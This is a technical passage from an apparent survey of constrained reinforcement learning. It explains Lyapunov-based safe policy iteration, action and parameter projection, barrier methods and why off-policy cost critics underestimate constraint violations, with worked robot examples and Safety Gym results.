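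In the side-passage example, let the baseline be the robot's original policy (10% at both decisions, 10 contacts on average). The robot faces the decision inside in 10% of episodes, so if only these two decisions can receive an allowance, the linear program puts all of it inside, at 15/0.1 = 150. The budget is now 25 at the entrance and 250 inside, and trying the gap still leads to 1,000 contacts. A new policy may therefore enter with probability at most 25/250, or 10%, and try the gap with probability at most 250/1,000, or 25%.

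Using both probabilities in full results in exactly 25 contacts. The candidate that CPO accepted, which uses 17.5% at both decisions and actually results in 30.6 contacts, fails the condition at the entrance.

An equal allowance of 13.6 at each decision would instead let the robot enter 22% of the time and try the gap 11.4% of the time. The total is again 25 contacts, so the choice of allowance determines where the new policy may take more risk. A larger allowance does not always permit more, because allowing more contacts inside the passage raises the number counted against entering it. Without the allowance inside, the robot could enter 23.6% of the time rather than 22%.

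### A constant allowance and the effect of an error

A simpler option is to give every state the same allowance:

ε = (d − J_C(π_B)) / E[T]

where E[T] is the average length of the baseline's episodes. If the limit is 5, the baseline costs 3 and its episodes last 20 steps on average, the allowance is 0.1 per step. The budget at the start is 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5, exactly the limit.

The budget includes an allowance for each remaining step, so a policy cannot gain extra allowance by taking more steps. If the condition compared only the baseline's future costs, a policy that took 50 steps could add 0.1 at each one and reach a total of 8.

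The guarantee is only as accurate as the estimate of the baseline's cost. Suppose the algorithm estimates this cost at 2 when it is really 3. It then sets the allowance to (5 − 2)/20 = 0.15 and calculates a total of 5. The true bound is 3 + 20 × 0.15 = 6, so the next policy can pass every check and still exceed the limit by 1. In general, the bound rises by the amount of the underestimate. A constant underestimate does not build up over successive updates, because each update starts again from the same limit.

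Underestimating the episode length has a similar effect. If the algorithm estimates 16 steps instead of 20, the allowance is 0.125 and the true bound is 5.5. When the average length takes a lot of computation to find, Chow and colleagues suggest using the maximum length instead. This is safe but can leave most of the spare budget unused. With a maximum of 200 steps, the allowance falls to 0.01, and the budget at the start is only 3.2.

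### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Chow and colleagues build two planning algorithms on this condition. Safe policy iteration (SPI) repeats the following steps:

1. Take the current policy as the baseline, compute its cost and use the linear program to find the allowances and the Lyapunov function.
2. Compute the current policy's expected return from every state.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that give the highest expected return among those that meet the Lyapunov condition.

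If the first policy is feasible, so are all later ones, by the proof above. The return also never falls, because the algorithm can keep the current policy if nothing better is available. The current policy always meets its own condition, since the allowances are never negative. Adding small terms that make the solution of each optimisation problem unique also makes the sequence of policies converge.

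Safe value iteration (SVI) keeps a table of action values and updates it by looking one step ahead, instead of computing the full return of each policy. Each update considers only policies that meet the current condition, and SVI builds the next Lyapunov function from the policy it chooses. Chow and colleagues prove that SVI converges and that its policies stay feasible, but their result for SVI does not guarantee that the return rises at every iteration.

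Both algorithms need a finite number of states and actions, known transition probabilities and a feasible starting policy. Knowing the transition probabilities is a strong assumption for a guarantee about training. An agent that knows them, along with all costs and rewards, can plan before it acts, so an unsafe intermediate policy would do no harm. It could also find the optimum directly, since Chow and colleagues point out that a single, larger linear program solves a known finite CMDP exactly.

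The practical advantage of SPI and SVI in this setting is that they run faster than the exact linear program. On a grid with 3,600 states, each round of policy updates took about 25 seconds. SPI needed 60 rounds (about 25 minutes) and SVI needed about 200 (about 83 minutes), while the linear program took more than two and a half hours.

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to gather data. The number of episodes that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* requires for strict feasibility matches the theoretical minimum for an agent that can sample transitions from any state. SPI's proof does not account for this data gathering. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods for safety during training still typically assume known or stable dynamics and an existing safe controller.

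### Why feasible updates can miss the best policy

SPI can stop at a poor policy even when its model is exact. Suppose the robot earns 10 for entering the side passage and 1 for trying the gap. The best feasible policy always enters and tries the gap 2.5% of the time, for a return of 10.025. If the starting policy enters 10% of the time and tries the gap on 10% of its entries, SPI gives the whole allowance to the decision inside. The robot still enters 10% of the time but tries the gap on 25% of its entries, for a return of 1.025. The new policy uses all 25 permitted contacts, so the next allowance is zero and the policy stops changing.

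The Lyapunov function rules out the better policy because it is based on the baseline's risk in the passage. Entering is safe for a robot that seldom tries the gap, but the baseline tries it 10% of the time, which makes the budget inside at least 100. To allow the best policy, the auxiliary cost would have to be 22.5 at the entrance and −75 inside, and the linear program doesn't allow negative values.

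Chow and colleagues prove that an auxiliary cost of this kind always exists if negative values are allowed. It makes L equal to the optimal policy's own future cost, but calculating it requires the optimal policy. They therefore use an upper bound on its size,

ε*(s) = 2 · T̄ · c_max · D_TV(s)

where T̄ is the maximum episode length, c_max is the largest cost of a step, and D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between the baseline and an optimal policy in state s. If the baseline is close enough to that optimal policy, the policies that meet the resulting condition include it, and ordinary dynamic programming finds an optimal policy among them. "Close enough" means that in every state

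ε*(s) ≤ min{ (d − J_C(π_B)) / T̄ , c_max · (T̄·c_max − D̄) / (T̄·c_max + D̄) }

where D̄ is the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state.

This premise is very hard to meet. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 3, episodes of up to 200 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the first term in the minimum restricts D_TV to 0.000025. A baseline that chooses an action half the time would have to be within 0.0025 percentage points of the optimal probability. The second term can be even stricter. If a robot can stay wedged against a crate for all 1,000 steps, then D̄ = T̄·c_max and this term is zero, so the baseline would already have to be optimal. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that even checking the premise is difficult, because it requires a good estimate of the distance to the optimum. They do not claim that SPI or SVI is optimal, but they report that both often come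 close in practice.

The Lyapunov method requires closeness to the optimum only for its optimality theorem, although *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) describes it as a requirement of the method's theory. The feasibility result does not need it and also puts no limit on how far one update may move. The paper's own method adds the expected cost so far to the expected cost still to come and limits the sum in each state. Its feasibility theorem requires successive policies to be close, and with the numbers above the largest permitted distance is again 0.000025. Such steps would be far too small to be practical, but an algorithm can at least enforce them, which is not possible for closeness to an unknown optimum.

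### Learning from a replay buffer

For problems with an unknown model or too many states to list, Chow and colleagues developed two off-policy algorithms. Safe DQN (SDQN) is a version of SVI, and safe DPI (SDPI), where DPI is an approximate form of policy iteration, is a version of SPI. Both train separate neural networks on records from a replay buffer. One estimates return, as in DQN. A cost critic Q_C estimates the baseline's future cost, and a third network, Q_T, estimates the number of steps left in the episode. For a recorded transition from s to s′, the targets for the last two are

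y_C = c(s) + Q_C(s′, a′) and y_T = 1 + Q_T(s′, a′), averaged over the baseline's choice of a′

The algorithm then sets the constant allowance to (d − Q_C)/Q_T, evaluated at the start of the episode, and combines the two estimates into Q_L = Q_C + ε·Q_T. For each sampled state it solves a small linear program, which maximises expected return subject to

Σₐ ( π(a|s) − π_B(a|s) ) · Q_L(s,a) ≤ ε

Suppose the allowance is 0.1 and the robot has two routes from its current position. A careful route has an expected cost of 2 and takes 10 steps, so its Q_L is 3. A quick route has an expected cost of 3 and takes 6 steps, so its Q_L is 3.6. If the baseline always takes the careful route, the new policy may take the quick one with probability at most 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If only cost counted, the maximum would be 10%. Jeddi and colleagues point out that including the step count favours policies that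 finish safely in fewer steps.

A large problem has too many states to store a separate solution for each, so the algorithms train a policy network to reproduce the calculated action probabilities, which is called policy distillation. SDQN trains its return estimate on the best permitted action in the next state, while SDPI evaluates the current policy and then improves it. SDPI can also take a partial step toward the new policy. If the old and new policies both meet the Lyapunov condition in every state, any mixture of their action probabilities does too, because the condition is linear in those probabilities.

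In the step from SPI to these algorithms, several premises of the feasibility proof disappear.

- The baseline's cost is now an estimate, and any underestimate at the start of the episode raises the bound by the same amount, as in the example above. Stored data can make such underestimates more likely.
- Q_L must also be accurate for actions that the baseline rarely takes, since the condition compares actions within the same state. If Q_L is 0.4 too low for the quick route in the example, the robot may take that route half the time instead of 17%.
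- The algorithm solves the linear program only for states in its samples. In all other states, whether the policy meets the condition depends on how well the network generalises.
- The policy network reproduces the solutions only approximately. If its errors exceed the allowance by an average of 0.05 at each of 20 steps, the bound rises by another 1.

The networks also have to adapt to a changing baseline. In the experiments, the algorithms made 10 training updates after adding each 100-step episode to the buffer, and replaced the baseline every 50 episodes. The cost critic thus had 500 updates to learn the cost of a new baseline before the next replacement.

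Chow and colleagues expect SDPI to keep SPI's safety and steady improvement if the approximation errors are low, but they do not prove a bound on cost in terms of those errors. The linear program also needs a finite list of actions, as they note in their 2019 paper on continuous control. The 2018 paper sketches an approximation for continuous actions, but its experiments use only a grid.

### Planning on the grid

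The test problem is a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. It earns a reward of 1,000 for arriving and loses 1 per move. Obstacles do not block the way, but each step the agent spends on one counts 1 towards the limit. In the standard version, 30% of the cells are obstacles, the limit is 5 and episodes last up to 200 steps. Noise sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell with a probability of 5%.

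Chow and colleagues first gave the planning algorithms the exact model and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. They started every method from the policy with the lowest possible cost and averaged the results over 20 trials. Their comparison included the Lagrangian method and two cautious substitutes for the cost limit. The step-wise substitute spreads the limit evenly over the longest possible episode. The super-martingale substitute first restricts the allowed policies using a pessimistic bound on future cost, then takes return into account.

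| Method | Cost | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe policy iteration | Within the limit at every density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | Within the limit at every density | Near-optimal with few obstacles, lower with many |
| Step-wise substitute | Within the limit | Close to the starting policy |
| Super-martingale substitute | Within the limit | Close to the starting policy |
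| Lagrangian | Over the limit with many obstacles | Near-optimal in most settings |

A condition at each state can be too cautious, as the step-wise method shows. Its allowance is 5/200, so the agent's chance of being on an obstacle at the next step may never exceed 2.5%. A cell with obstacles on three sides breaks this condition through noise alone, since each one adds a risk of 1.25%. The agent can also never cross an obstacle on purpose, although the total limit permits five crossings. A Lyapunov function avoids this because its allowance varies from state to state, so the agent can incur several units of cost at one obstacle if it needs fewer elsewhere.

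These results support SPI as a planner, since it kept to the limit without losing much return. SVI also kept to the limit, but its performance declined with more obstacles, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Both methods planned with a known model, so the results provide no evidence about safety during exploration.

### Learning on the grid

In the learning experiments, the agent no longer knew the model. Chow and colleagues tested SDQN and SDPI with limits of 1 and 5, using either the agent's position or an image of the whole grid as input. They compared these algorithms with unconstrained DQN and DPI, and with Lagrangian versions whose multiplier they chose through an extensive search.

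SDQN and SDPI learned to reach the goal within the limit, in some cases with returns similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. The Lagrangian versions often earned less and broke the limit more during training, and their results depended heavily on the starting conditions. With a limit of 5 and the agent's position as input, the Lagrangian versions did not stay safe throughout. Versions that learned the multiplier during training did about as badly or worse.

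Chow and colleagues made the tasks harder by starting the learning algorithms from a randomised policy, although the theory and both algorithms call for a feasible one. They report that once an algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. The experiments therefore show that the method can keep a policy safe despite the approximations, but not that it avoids violations from the start. The paper does not report the total constraint cost incurred before the first safe policy.

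It is also unclear how much the Lyapunov condition helps in that early period. If the baseline's total cost is 7, the limit is 5 and episodes last 20 steps, the formula gives an allowance of −0.1. The new policy would then have to lower the budget in every state. In any state where no available action does this, the linear program has no solution. For this reason, Mhamed and Gu argue that the Lyapunov method needs another optimiser to find its first feasible policy.

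Satija and colleagues tested the Lyapunov method again, against their own competing method, on a smaller grid of 12 by 12 cells with the same obstacle density and noise. Each obstacle cost 10 and the limit was 20, so the agent could cross two. They started from a random policy and ran 20 seeds. Their method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov method but earned less reward, and both exceeded the limit early in training. This confirms the problem of an unsafe start. However, both methods used n-step SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, so the results don't show how SDQN and SDPI would perform with their replay buffers.

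## Lyapunov methods for continuous actions, with on-policy and off-policy versions

SDQN and SDPI solve a small linear program in each sampled state, with one unknown for each action. A robot that sets its speed and steering on a continuous scale has infinitely many actions, so the program would have infinitely many unknowns. Its sensor readings are also continuous, so it has infinitely many states. The Lyapunov condition limits how much a new policy may raise the expected future cost in each state, so the robot has infinitely many conditions to meet.

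*Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of their 2019 paper, proposes two remedies. One corrects the policy network's parameters at each update, and the other corrects each action just before the robot carries it out. Both work with PPO, which is on-policy, and DDPG, which is off-policy.

Both remedies give every state the same allowance. With discounting, this is

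ε = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B))

so with a discount factor of 0.99, a baseline cost of 15 contacts and a limit of 25, the allowance is 0.1 in each state. A constant allowance also simplifies the Lyapunov function. Its action values differ from those of an ordinary cost critic Q_C only by a constant, which cancels when the condition compares two actions in the same state.

### Projecting the policy's parameters

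Write x for the change in the network's parameters, and b(s) for the gradient of the expected cost in state s, averaged over the policy's actions. For small changes, the Lyapunov condition becomes

b(s)ᵀx ≤ ε in every state s

This is linear in x, but there is still one inequality per state. Checking only the worst state would be equivalent, but a maximum over states is not differentiable and can make gradient descent unstable. Chow and colleagues therefore average the inequality over the states in the current policy's latest trajectories, as TRPO does with the KL divergence. With b̄ for the average gradient, the condition is b̄ᵀx ≤ (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B)), or

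J_C(π_B) + b̄ᵀx/(1−γ) ≤ d

This is CPO's linear cost constraint, because b̄/(1−γ) is the gradient of CPO's cost surrogate. The objective is also nearly the same, except that a penalty on KL divergence replaces the hard trust region. Chow and colleagues point out that CPO without its line search is therefore a special case of their on-policy method.

A single update can combine a trust region, which limits how far the policy moves, with a Lyapunov condition, which limits how much cost the move may add. Safety depends more on whether the cost condition applies in every state or only on average than on whether a method is called "trust region" or "Lyapunov".

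The robot squeezes past a crate 10% of the time. Squeezing past leads to 21 further contacts and going round leads to 14.3, a difference of 6.7. An allowance of 0.1 in that state lets the probability of squeezing past rise by 0.1/6.7, or 1.5 percentage points. If the robot spends 1% of its discounted time beside crates and behaves as before elsewhere, the average condition permits an increase of 10 contacts beside a crate. Always squeezing past adds only 6, so the average condition allows it.

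Averaging permits larger steps, but it brings back the error that the Lyapunov proof avoided. In the side-passage example, the condition at each state rejected the candidate, which actually causes 30.6 contacts. When the condition is averaged over the old policy's visits, the candidate appears to add only 15 contacts. This is exactly the unused part of the limit, so the averaged condition accepts the candidate, as CPO did.

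### Projecting each action

The second remedy keeps a separate condition for each state but applies it only when the robot reaches that state. It adds a safety layer to the policy network, and this layer replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced the layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* for limits on single steps, such as a maximum temperature in a data centre. A network predicts how an action will change the measured quantity one step later. They report no violations while DDPG trained in simulation, but the network had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended early whenever the agent broke a constraint. The method suits systems where actions take effect within a few steps.

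Chow and colleagues replace the one-step prediction with the cost critic, so that the layer can enforce a limit on total cost. Write π_θ(s) for the action that the network proposes, and h for the gradient of Q_C(s,a) with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action π_B(s). The layer solves

minimise ½‖a − π_θ(s)‖², subject to hᵀ(a − π_B(s)) ≤ ε

and the solution is

a = π_θ(s) − λh, with λ = max(0, (hᵀ(π_θ(s) − π_B(s)) − ε) / hᵀh)

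The 2019 version by Chow and colleagues has a plus sign before the correction, which would make an unsafe action worse. The minus sign here matches the later version and the proof by Dalal and colleagues.

Suppose the robot has a crate ahead on its right. An action consists of a speed and a steering command, with positive values steering right. The baseline would choose (0.5, 0) and the network proposes (0.9, 0.3). The gradient h is (3, 4), so both more speed and more steering to the right raise the expected number of contacts. The calculation is as follows:

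1. The proposal adds 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected contacts, while the allowance is 0.1.
2. The correction factor is λ = (2.4 − 0.1)/25 = 0.092.
3. The new action is (0.9 − 0.276, 0.3 − 0.368) = (0.624, −0.068).

The robot still drives faster than the baseline, but it now steers slightly left. The added cost is 3 × 0.124 − 4 × 0.068 = 0.1, which is exactly the allowance.

This result assumes that cost is linear in the action. Suppose the true cost also includes a quadratic term equal to ten times the squared distance from the baseline's action. The corrected action is 0.14 away from the baseline's, so this term adds 0.2 and the true increase is 0.3. If this happened in every state, the discounted total would be 15 + 0.3/(1−0.99) = 45 contacts instead of 25.

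The 2020 version reduces this error with a mixing weight η, which pulls the action towards the baseline before the projection. With η = 0.5, the layer starts from the midpoint (0.7, 0.15) and returns (0.568, −0.026). This is about half as far from the baseline's action, and the total in the same worst case falls to about 30. However, the mixing also makes the robot change its behaviour more slowly.

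### Training through the safety layer

Because the layer is a simple formula, a learning algorithm can compute gradients through it and train the whole network at once. Chow and colleagues consider this an advantage over CPO, whose line search and conjugate gradient steps prevent end-to-end training.

But the layer also maps different proposals to the same action. In the example, it would also correct a proposal of (1.2, 0.7) to (0.624, −0.068), because the two proposals differ only along h. Both lead to the same return, so the gradient contains no information about how far the network's proposal was from being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. They compare training through the projection with treating it as part of the environment, and find that aliasing does more harm in the first case.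 A penalty on the size of the correction can fix this, and training through the projection then matches or beats the alternative in a range of tasks. Chow and colleagues' method has no such penalty, so the advantage they claim depends on adding one.

The baseline also causes a practical problem because it is the previous policy with its own safety layer, which in turn refers to the policy before that. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* notes that an exact implementation would have to store every earlier policy. The alternative is policy distillation, as in SDQN and SDPI, but distillation errors can cause constraint violations.

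### Which data the DDPG version uses

The DDPG versions are less off-policy than their name suggests, because every iteration in the pseudocode starts by running the current policy to collect new trajectories, whichever learning algorithm is used.

| Quantity | DDPG version | PPO version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates of future return and cost | May use the replay buffer | New trajectories |
| States used in the policy update | New trajectories | New trajectories |
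| Weight on cost, for parameter projection | New trajectories and the critics | New trajectories and the estimates from them |
| Current policy's total cost, which sets the allowance | Cost critic at the starting state | Cost estimate at the starting state |

Stored data can therefore reduce the experience needed to train the critics, but the robot still has to run each new policy. Ordinary DDPG also takes the states for its policy update from the buffer.

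The last row matters most for safety. The algorithm estimates how much of the limit is unused with a critic that may have learned mostly from older policies. As with SDQN and SDPI, any underestimate by this critic raises the bound on the true cost by the same amount. Averaging the costs in the algorithm's new trajectories instead would avoid this bias but add some sampling noise.

### DDPG and PPO under the same constraint

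Chow and colleagues tested both projections with both learning algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, before a separate study of robot navigation. The MuJoCo tests are close to a controlled comparison of on-policy and off-policy learning, because the method for enforcing the limit stays the same. Each result covers ten random seeds.

| Task | Source of cost | Longest episode | Limit, DDPG | Limit, PPO |
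| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | Steps above a speed of 1 | 200 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Steps outside a strip | 65 steps | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Bombs collected | 15 steps | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | Bombs collected | 500 steps | 10 | 5 |

In most tasks, the projection methods soon brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while the cost of the Lagrangian versions moved back and forth across the limit. The exception was Point-Circle, where the Lagrangian version of PPO did about as well as the projections, and the Lagrangian version of DDPG earned a much higher return but broke the limit more often.

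On the half-cheetah and both Gather tasks, the DDPG versions usually learned faster than the PPO versions but kept to the limit less well. Chow and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the reuse of stored data. They attribute the weaker control to covariate shift, meaning that the data came from a different policy than the one being trained.

The evidence that PPO controls cost better is stronger than the evidence that DDPG learns faster. In both Gather tasks, DDPG's cost limit was twice PPO's because, according to the 2019 version, PPO could satisfy lower limits. DDPG controlled cost less well even with the easier limit, so the first finding is credible. But the easier limit may have helped DDPG learn faster, and of the three tasks, only the half-cheetah compares learning speed at equal limits.

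The covariate shift explanation is plausible but untested. DDPG and PPO also differ in how they estimate future costs and update the policy, and Chow and colleagues chose the best settings for each algorithm separately. Starting each DDPG iteration with an empty buffer would have isolated the effect of old data.

Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and broke the limit less. Chow and colleagues suggest that this is because its updates are less conservative. But its constraint is stricter, since any policy that meets the condition in every state also meets it on average. A more likely reason is that the layer changes actions only where they are unsafe, whereas parameter projection applies the same weight on cost in every state.

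The experiments also provide little evidence about whether Lyapunov methods are better than CPO. The "CPO" in the comparison is the PPO version of parameter projection, which lacks the line search, one of CPO's safeguards. Chow and colleagues chose this version to save computation and to compare methods that all allow training by gradients.

The Gather tasks also subtract 10 or 20 points from the reward for each bomb, so even an agent that ignores the limit has a reason to avoid bombs. Achiam and colleagues used no such penalty and set much lower limits.

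Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms have no provable guarantee once neural networks estimate the costs. They therefore add a recovery rule like CPO's. They tried each algorithm with and without this rule and reported the best results, so their curves do not show how much of the safety comes from the projection.

### A barrier in place of the projection

Sikchi, Zhou and Held, in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, keep the Lyapunov condition but replace the projection with a barrier. Their method, LBPO, learns only from new data and uses a trust region, so it combines the two ideas in one update. To the loss that it minimises in each state it adds

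−β · log( ε − [ Q_C(s, π(s)) − Q_C(s, π_B(s)) ] )

The bracketed term is the cost that the new action adds. As this cost approaches the allowance, the logarithm tends to negative infinity, so the penalty grows without bound.

In practice, LBPO computes the gradient of this penalty only at the current policy, where the bracket is zero. The gradient there is β/ε times the gradient of the cost, so the barrier acts as a multiplier on the cost that grows as the unused part of the limit shrinks. With LBPO's usual β of 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 0.05 when the robot has 10 contacts left and 0.5 when it has one. Squeezing past the crate, with an advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 6, scores 2.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. The penalty therefore cancels the benefit of squeezing past before the robot reaches the limit, whereas a plain Lagrangian multiplier starts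 to rise only after a violation. LBPO then uses a line search to check the Lyapunov condition and the trust region.

The logarithm is undefined when the policy already exceeds the limit, because ε is then negative, so LBPO needs a safe initial policy. Sikchi and colleagues obtained one by training on cost alone, but they acknowledge that this training could be unsafe. For real machines, they suggest starting from a simple hand-designed controller.

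### Violations in Safety Gym

Sikchi and colleagues compared LBPO with CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and action projection, which they reimplemented because the original code was unavailable. They ran 20 million steps in each of 12 Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 25 and three random seeds. All the constrained methods started from the same safe policy. Each batch contained 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, so a run of LBPO uses about 670 policies.

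They also added a method called BACKTRACK, which has no safe projection at all. If the latest policy is within the limit, BACKTRACK maximises reward and ignores cost. If it is over the limit, BACKTRACK minimises cost and ignores reward. It therefore consists only of the recovery rule that CPO and action projection share. (The name has nothing to do with CPO's backtracking line search.)

The table gives the percentage of policies over the limit during training. The brackets show the final return as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's return.

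| Task | Lagrangian | CPO | Action projection | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point, goal 1 | 48 (83) | 79 (45) | 78 (45) | 85 (67) | 4 (48) |
| Point, goal 2 | 60 (20) | 75 (0) | 98 (0) | 94 (5) | 34 (3) |
| Point, push 1 | 51 (66) | 14 (38) | 12 (59) | 19 (53) | 0 (68) |
| Point, push 2 | 51 (48) | 66 (21) | 36 (22) | 77 (41) | 0 (36) |
| Car, goal 1 | 56 (45) | 89 (8) | 54 (10) | 79 (50) | 3 (38) |
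| Car, goal 2 | 61 (7) | 57 (17) | 68 (21) | 84 (16) | 0 (21) |
| Car, push 1 | 39 (70) | 10 (0) | 26 (43) | 23 (87) | 1 (49) |
| Car, push 2 | 58 (35) | 49 (40) | 23 (37) | 79 (40) | 3 (43) |
| Average | 53 (47) | 55 (21) | 49 (30) | 68 (45) | 6 (38) |

In the other four tasks, which use a four-legged robot, no constrained method achieved more than 8% of PPO's return, so the low violation counts there mean little.

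LBPO broke the limit far less often than the other methods in all eight tasks, and on average it earned more reward than CPO. But the violation percentages exaggerate the difference in harm, because a policy that averages 26 contacts counts the same as one that averages 200. CPO also targets the limit itself, while LBPO's barrier keeps the policy some way below it, where estimation errors matter less.

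A small test supports this explanation. Sikchi and colleagues gave an agent a reward and a cost that both equalled its distance from the starting point, so it could increase its reward only by increasing its cost. When they reduced the number of samples used to estimate cost, violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection but less for LBPO.

### Recovery as the explanation for earlier results

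The BACKTRACK results raise doubts about how CPO and action projection work. In theory, both prevent violations by choosing each new policy from a safe set, but about half their policies exceeded the limit. Sikchi and colleagues also counted recovery steps, which depart from that theory, over the first 400 updates. Both methods took many, often about as many as BACKTRACK.

A recovery rule alone can produce an average cost close to the limit, because BACKTRACK alternates between policies below and above the limit. A curve averaged over several runs could then look almost flat.

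The figures reported by Sikchi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that recovery is enough to explain the results of CPO and action projection. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than CPO in seven of the eight tasks and more than action projection in six, with the largest gaps in the second car-pushing task. The projections therefore seem to prevent some violations, but their returns were lower, at 21% and 30% of PPO's compared with 45% for BACKTRACK. The size of both effects is uncertain because the experiments used three seeds and a reimplementation of action projection.

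*CRPO* (2020) is a standalone method that alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost. It works with any standard policy update, including those of PPO, DDPG and SAC, and has a proof of convergence. But it switches to reducing cost only after a policy has violated a constraint.

The same is true of the recovery rules in CPO and the Lyapunov methods, so a cost curve that stays near the limit is not evidence that the projection keeps each policy safe. Showing that would require reporting how often the recovery rule acted, or turning the rule off.

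## Why learning from stored data makes cost limits harder to keep

When Chow and colleagues applied the same projections to DDPG and PPO, the DDPG versions kept to the cost limit less well, but the experiment could not show why. Three features of off-policy learning could explain the difference. Most of the states in a replay buffer come from older policies. The algorithm relies on a cost critic to assess safety, and the critic tends to underestimate cost. The behaviour policy also explores, so it can be less safe than the target policy.

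### States from older policies

An on-policy Lagrangian method can set its multiplier from the contacts in its latest batch. An off-policy version usually averages the cost critic over states drawn from the buffer. The critic's values are discounted totals, so the algorithm has to convert the limit per episode. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use the formula

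d_Q = d · (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. For a limit of 25 contacts in 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, d_Q is 2.5.

Suppose the critic is perfect and gives a value of 25 among the crates and almost zero on open floor. The robot has just found the shortcut and spends 16% of its time among the crates. Its average value is therefore 4.0, which corresponds to 40 contacts per episode. But most of the buffer dates from the detour, and only 8% of the stored states are among crates, so the average over the buffer is 2.0, or 20 contacts. Because 20 is below the limit of 25, the multiplier falls, even though the robot is exceeding the limit by 15.

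Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can last a long time, because a buffer of a million steps holds 1,000 episodes, so 100 episodes after the policy changes, only a tenth of the records are new. The mismatch can also keep the multiplier too high, because the buffer still contains many states among the crates after the robot returns to the detour. The multiplier already reacts late, and distribution shift delays it further.

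CPO's surrogate also uses states from an earlier policy, but that policy is only one update old, and the trust region limits how far the new policy can move from it. In a replay buffer, only the buffer's size limits how old a record can be.

Old data also makes the critic less accurate, since it contains few examples of the states and actions that the current policy prefers. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that Lagrangian methods are hard to use with stored data because they depend heavily on accurate on-policy estimates of cost. Its off-policy method, CVPO, first solves for better action probabilities that satisfy the cost limit, then trains the policy network to match them.

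### Underestimation by selection

A cost critic can be right on average for every action and still underestimate the cost of the actions a policy chooses. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The two estimates are then equally likely to be (8, 8), (8, 12), (12, 8) or (12, 12). If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 in three cases and 12 in one, so it averages 9 although the true cost is 10. With ten such actions, the average falls to 8.004.

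The bias then spreads, because each training target includes the critic's estimate for the next state. If that estimate is 1 too low, the target is also almost 1 too low. If the same selection happens at five successive steps, the estimate for the first state is about 4.9 too low.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and add that stored data worsens the problem because distribution shift increases the critic's errors. The argument applies only when the multiplier is above zero, because otherwise the cost estimates don't affect the policy. The bias therefore appears when the limit is restricting the policy, which is when an accurate estimate matters most.

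To test the argument, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, the plain Lagrangian version of SAC, on two tasks. They compared the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

Rare costs can produce low estimates even without selection. A network that starts with predictions near zero can learn about a danger only from examples of it. If one record in 1,000 contains a contact, 77% of training batches of 256 records contain none.

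### How the error misleads the multiplier

A reward critic that is wrong by the same amount for every action does no harm, because the policy depends only on how the actions rank. Wu and colleagues point out that a cost critic must also get the amount right, because the multiplier update compares its estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 25 contacts per episode and the robot makes 27, but the critic's estimate corresponds to 23. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.02 when it should rise by 0.02.

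More training does not correct this if the bias persists, because the multiplier settles only when the *estimated* cost equals the limit. With a constant underestimate of 4 contacts, the robot settles at 29 per episode, and its cumulative positive violation grows by 4 every episode from then on. PID control can damp the oscillation, but with the same critic it settles at the same wrong level. An on-policy Lagrangian method that measures the total cost from its latest batch avoids this particular error.

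### Exploration beyond the target policy

A third problem is that exploration noise can cause violations that the target policy would avoid, even with a perfect critic and a buffer full of recent states. Suppose a robot's target policy passes a crate with 10 centimetres to spare, and exploration noise shifts the robot's path sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot hits the crate on 16% of its passes in training, but never in a test without the noise.

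The target policy can therefore stay within the limit in every test while the behaviour policy breaks it throughout training. Many papers on off-policy methods plot only the cost of separate test episodes, which doesn't show these violations. A better critic alone cannot prevent them, because Q_C estimates the cost of following the target policy after the next action, rather than the behaviour policy.

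### Worst-case critics

An obvious remedy for low estimates is to add a margin. Qisong Yang and colleagues did this in 2021 with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. Its critic predicts both the mean μ_C and the variance v_C of the future cost. In the form given by *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the upper-tail estimate is

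ρ_α = μ_C + φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α · √v_C

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. If costs are normally distributed, ρ_α is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For the worst 10%, the factor in front of √v_C is 1.755. A policy that averages 15 contacts with a standard deviation of 8 thus has a ρ of 29 and fails a limit of 25.

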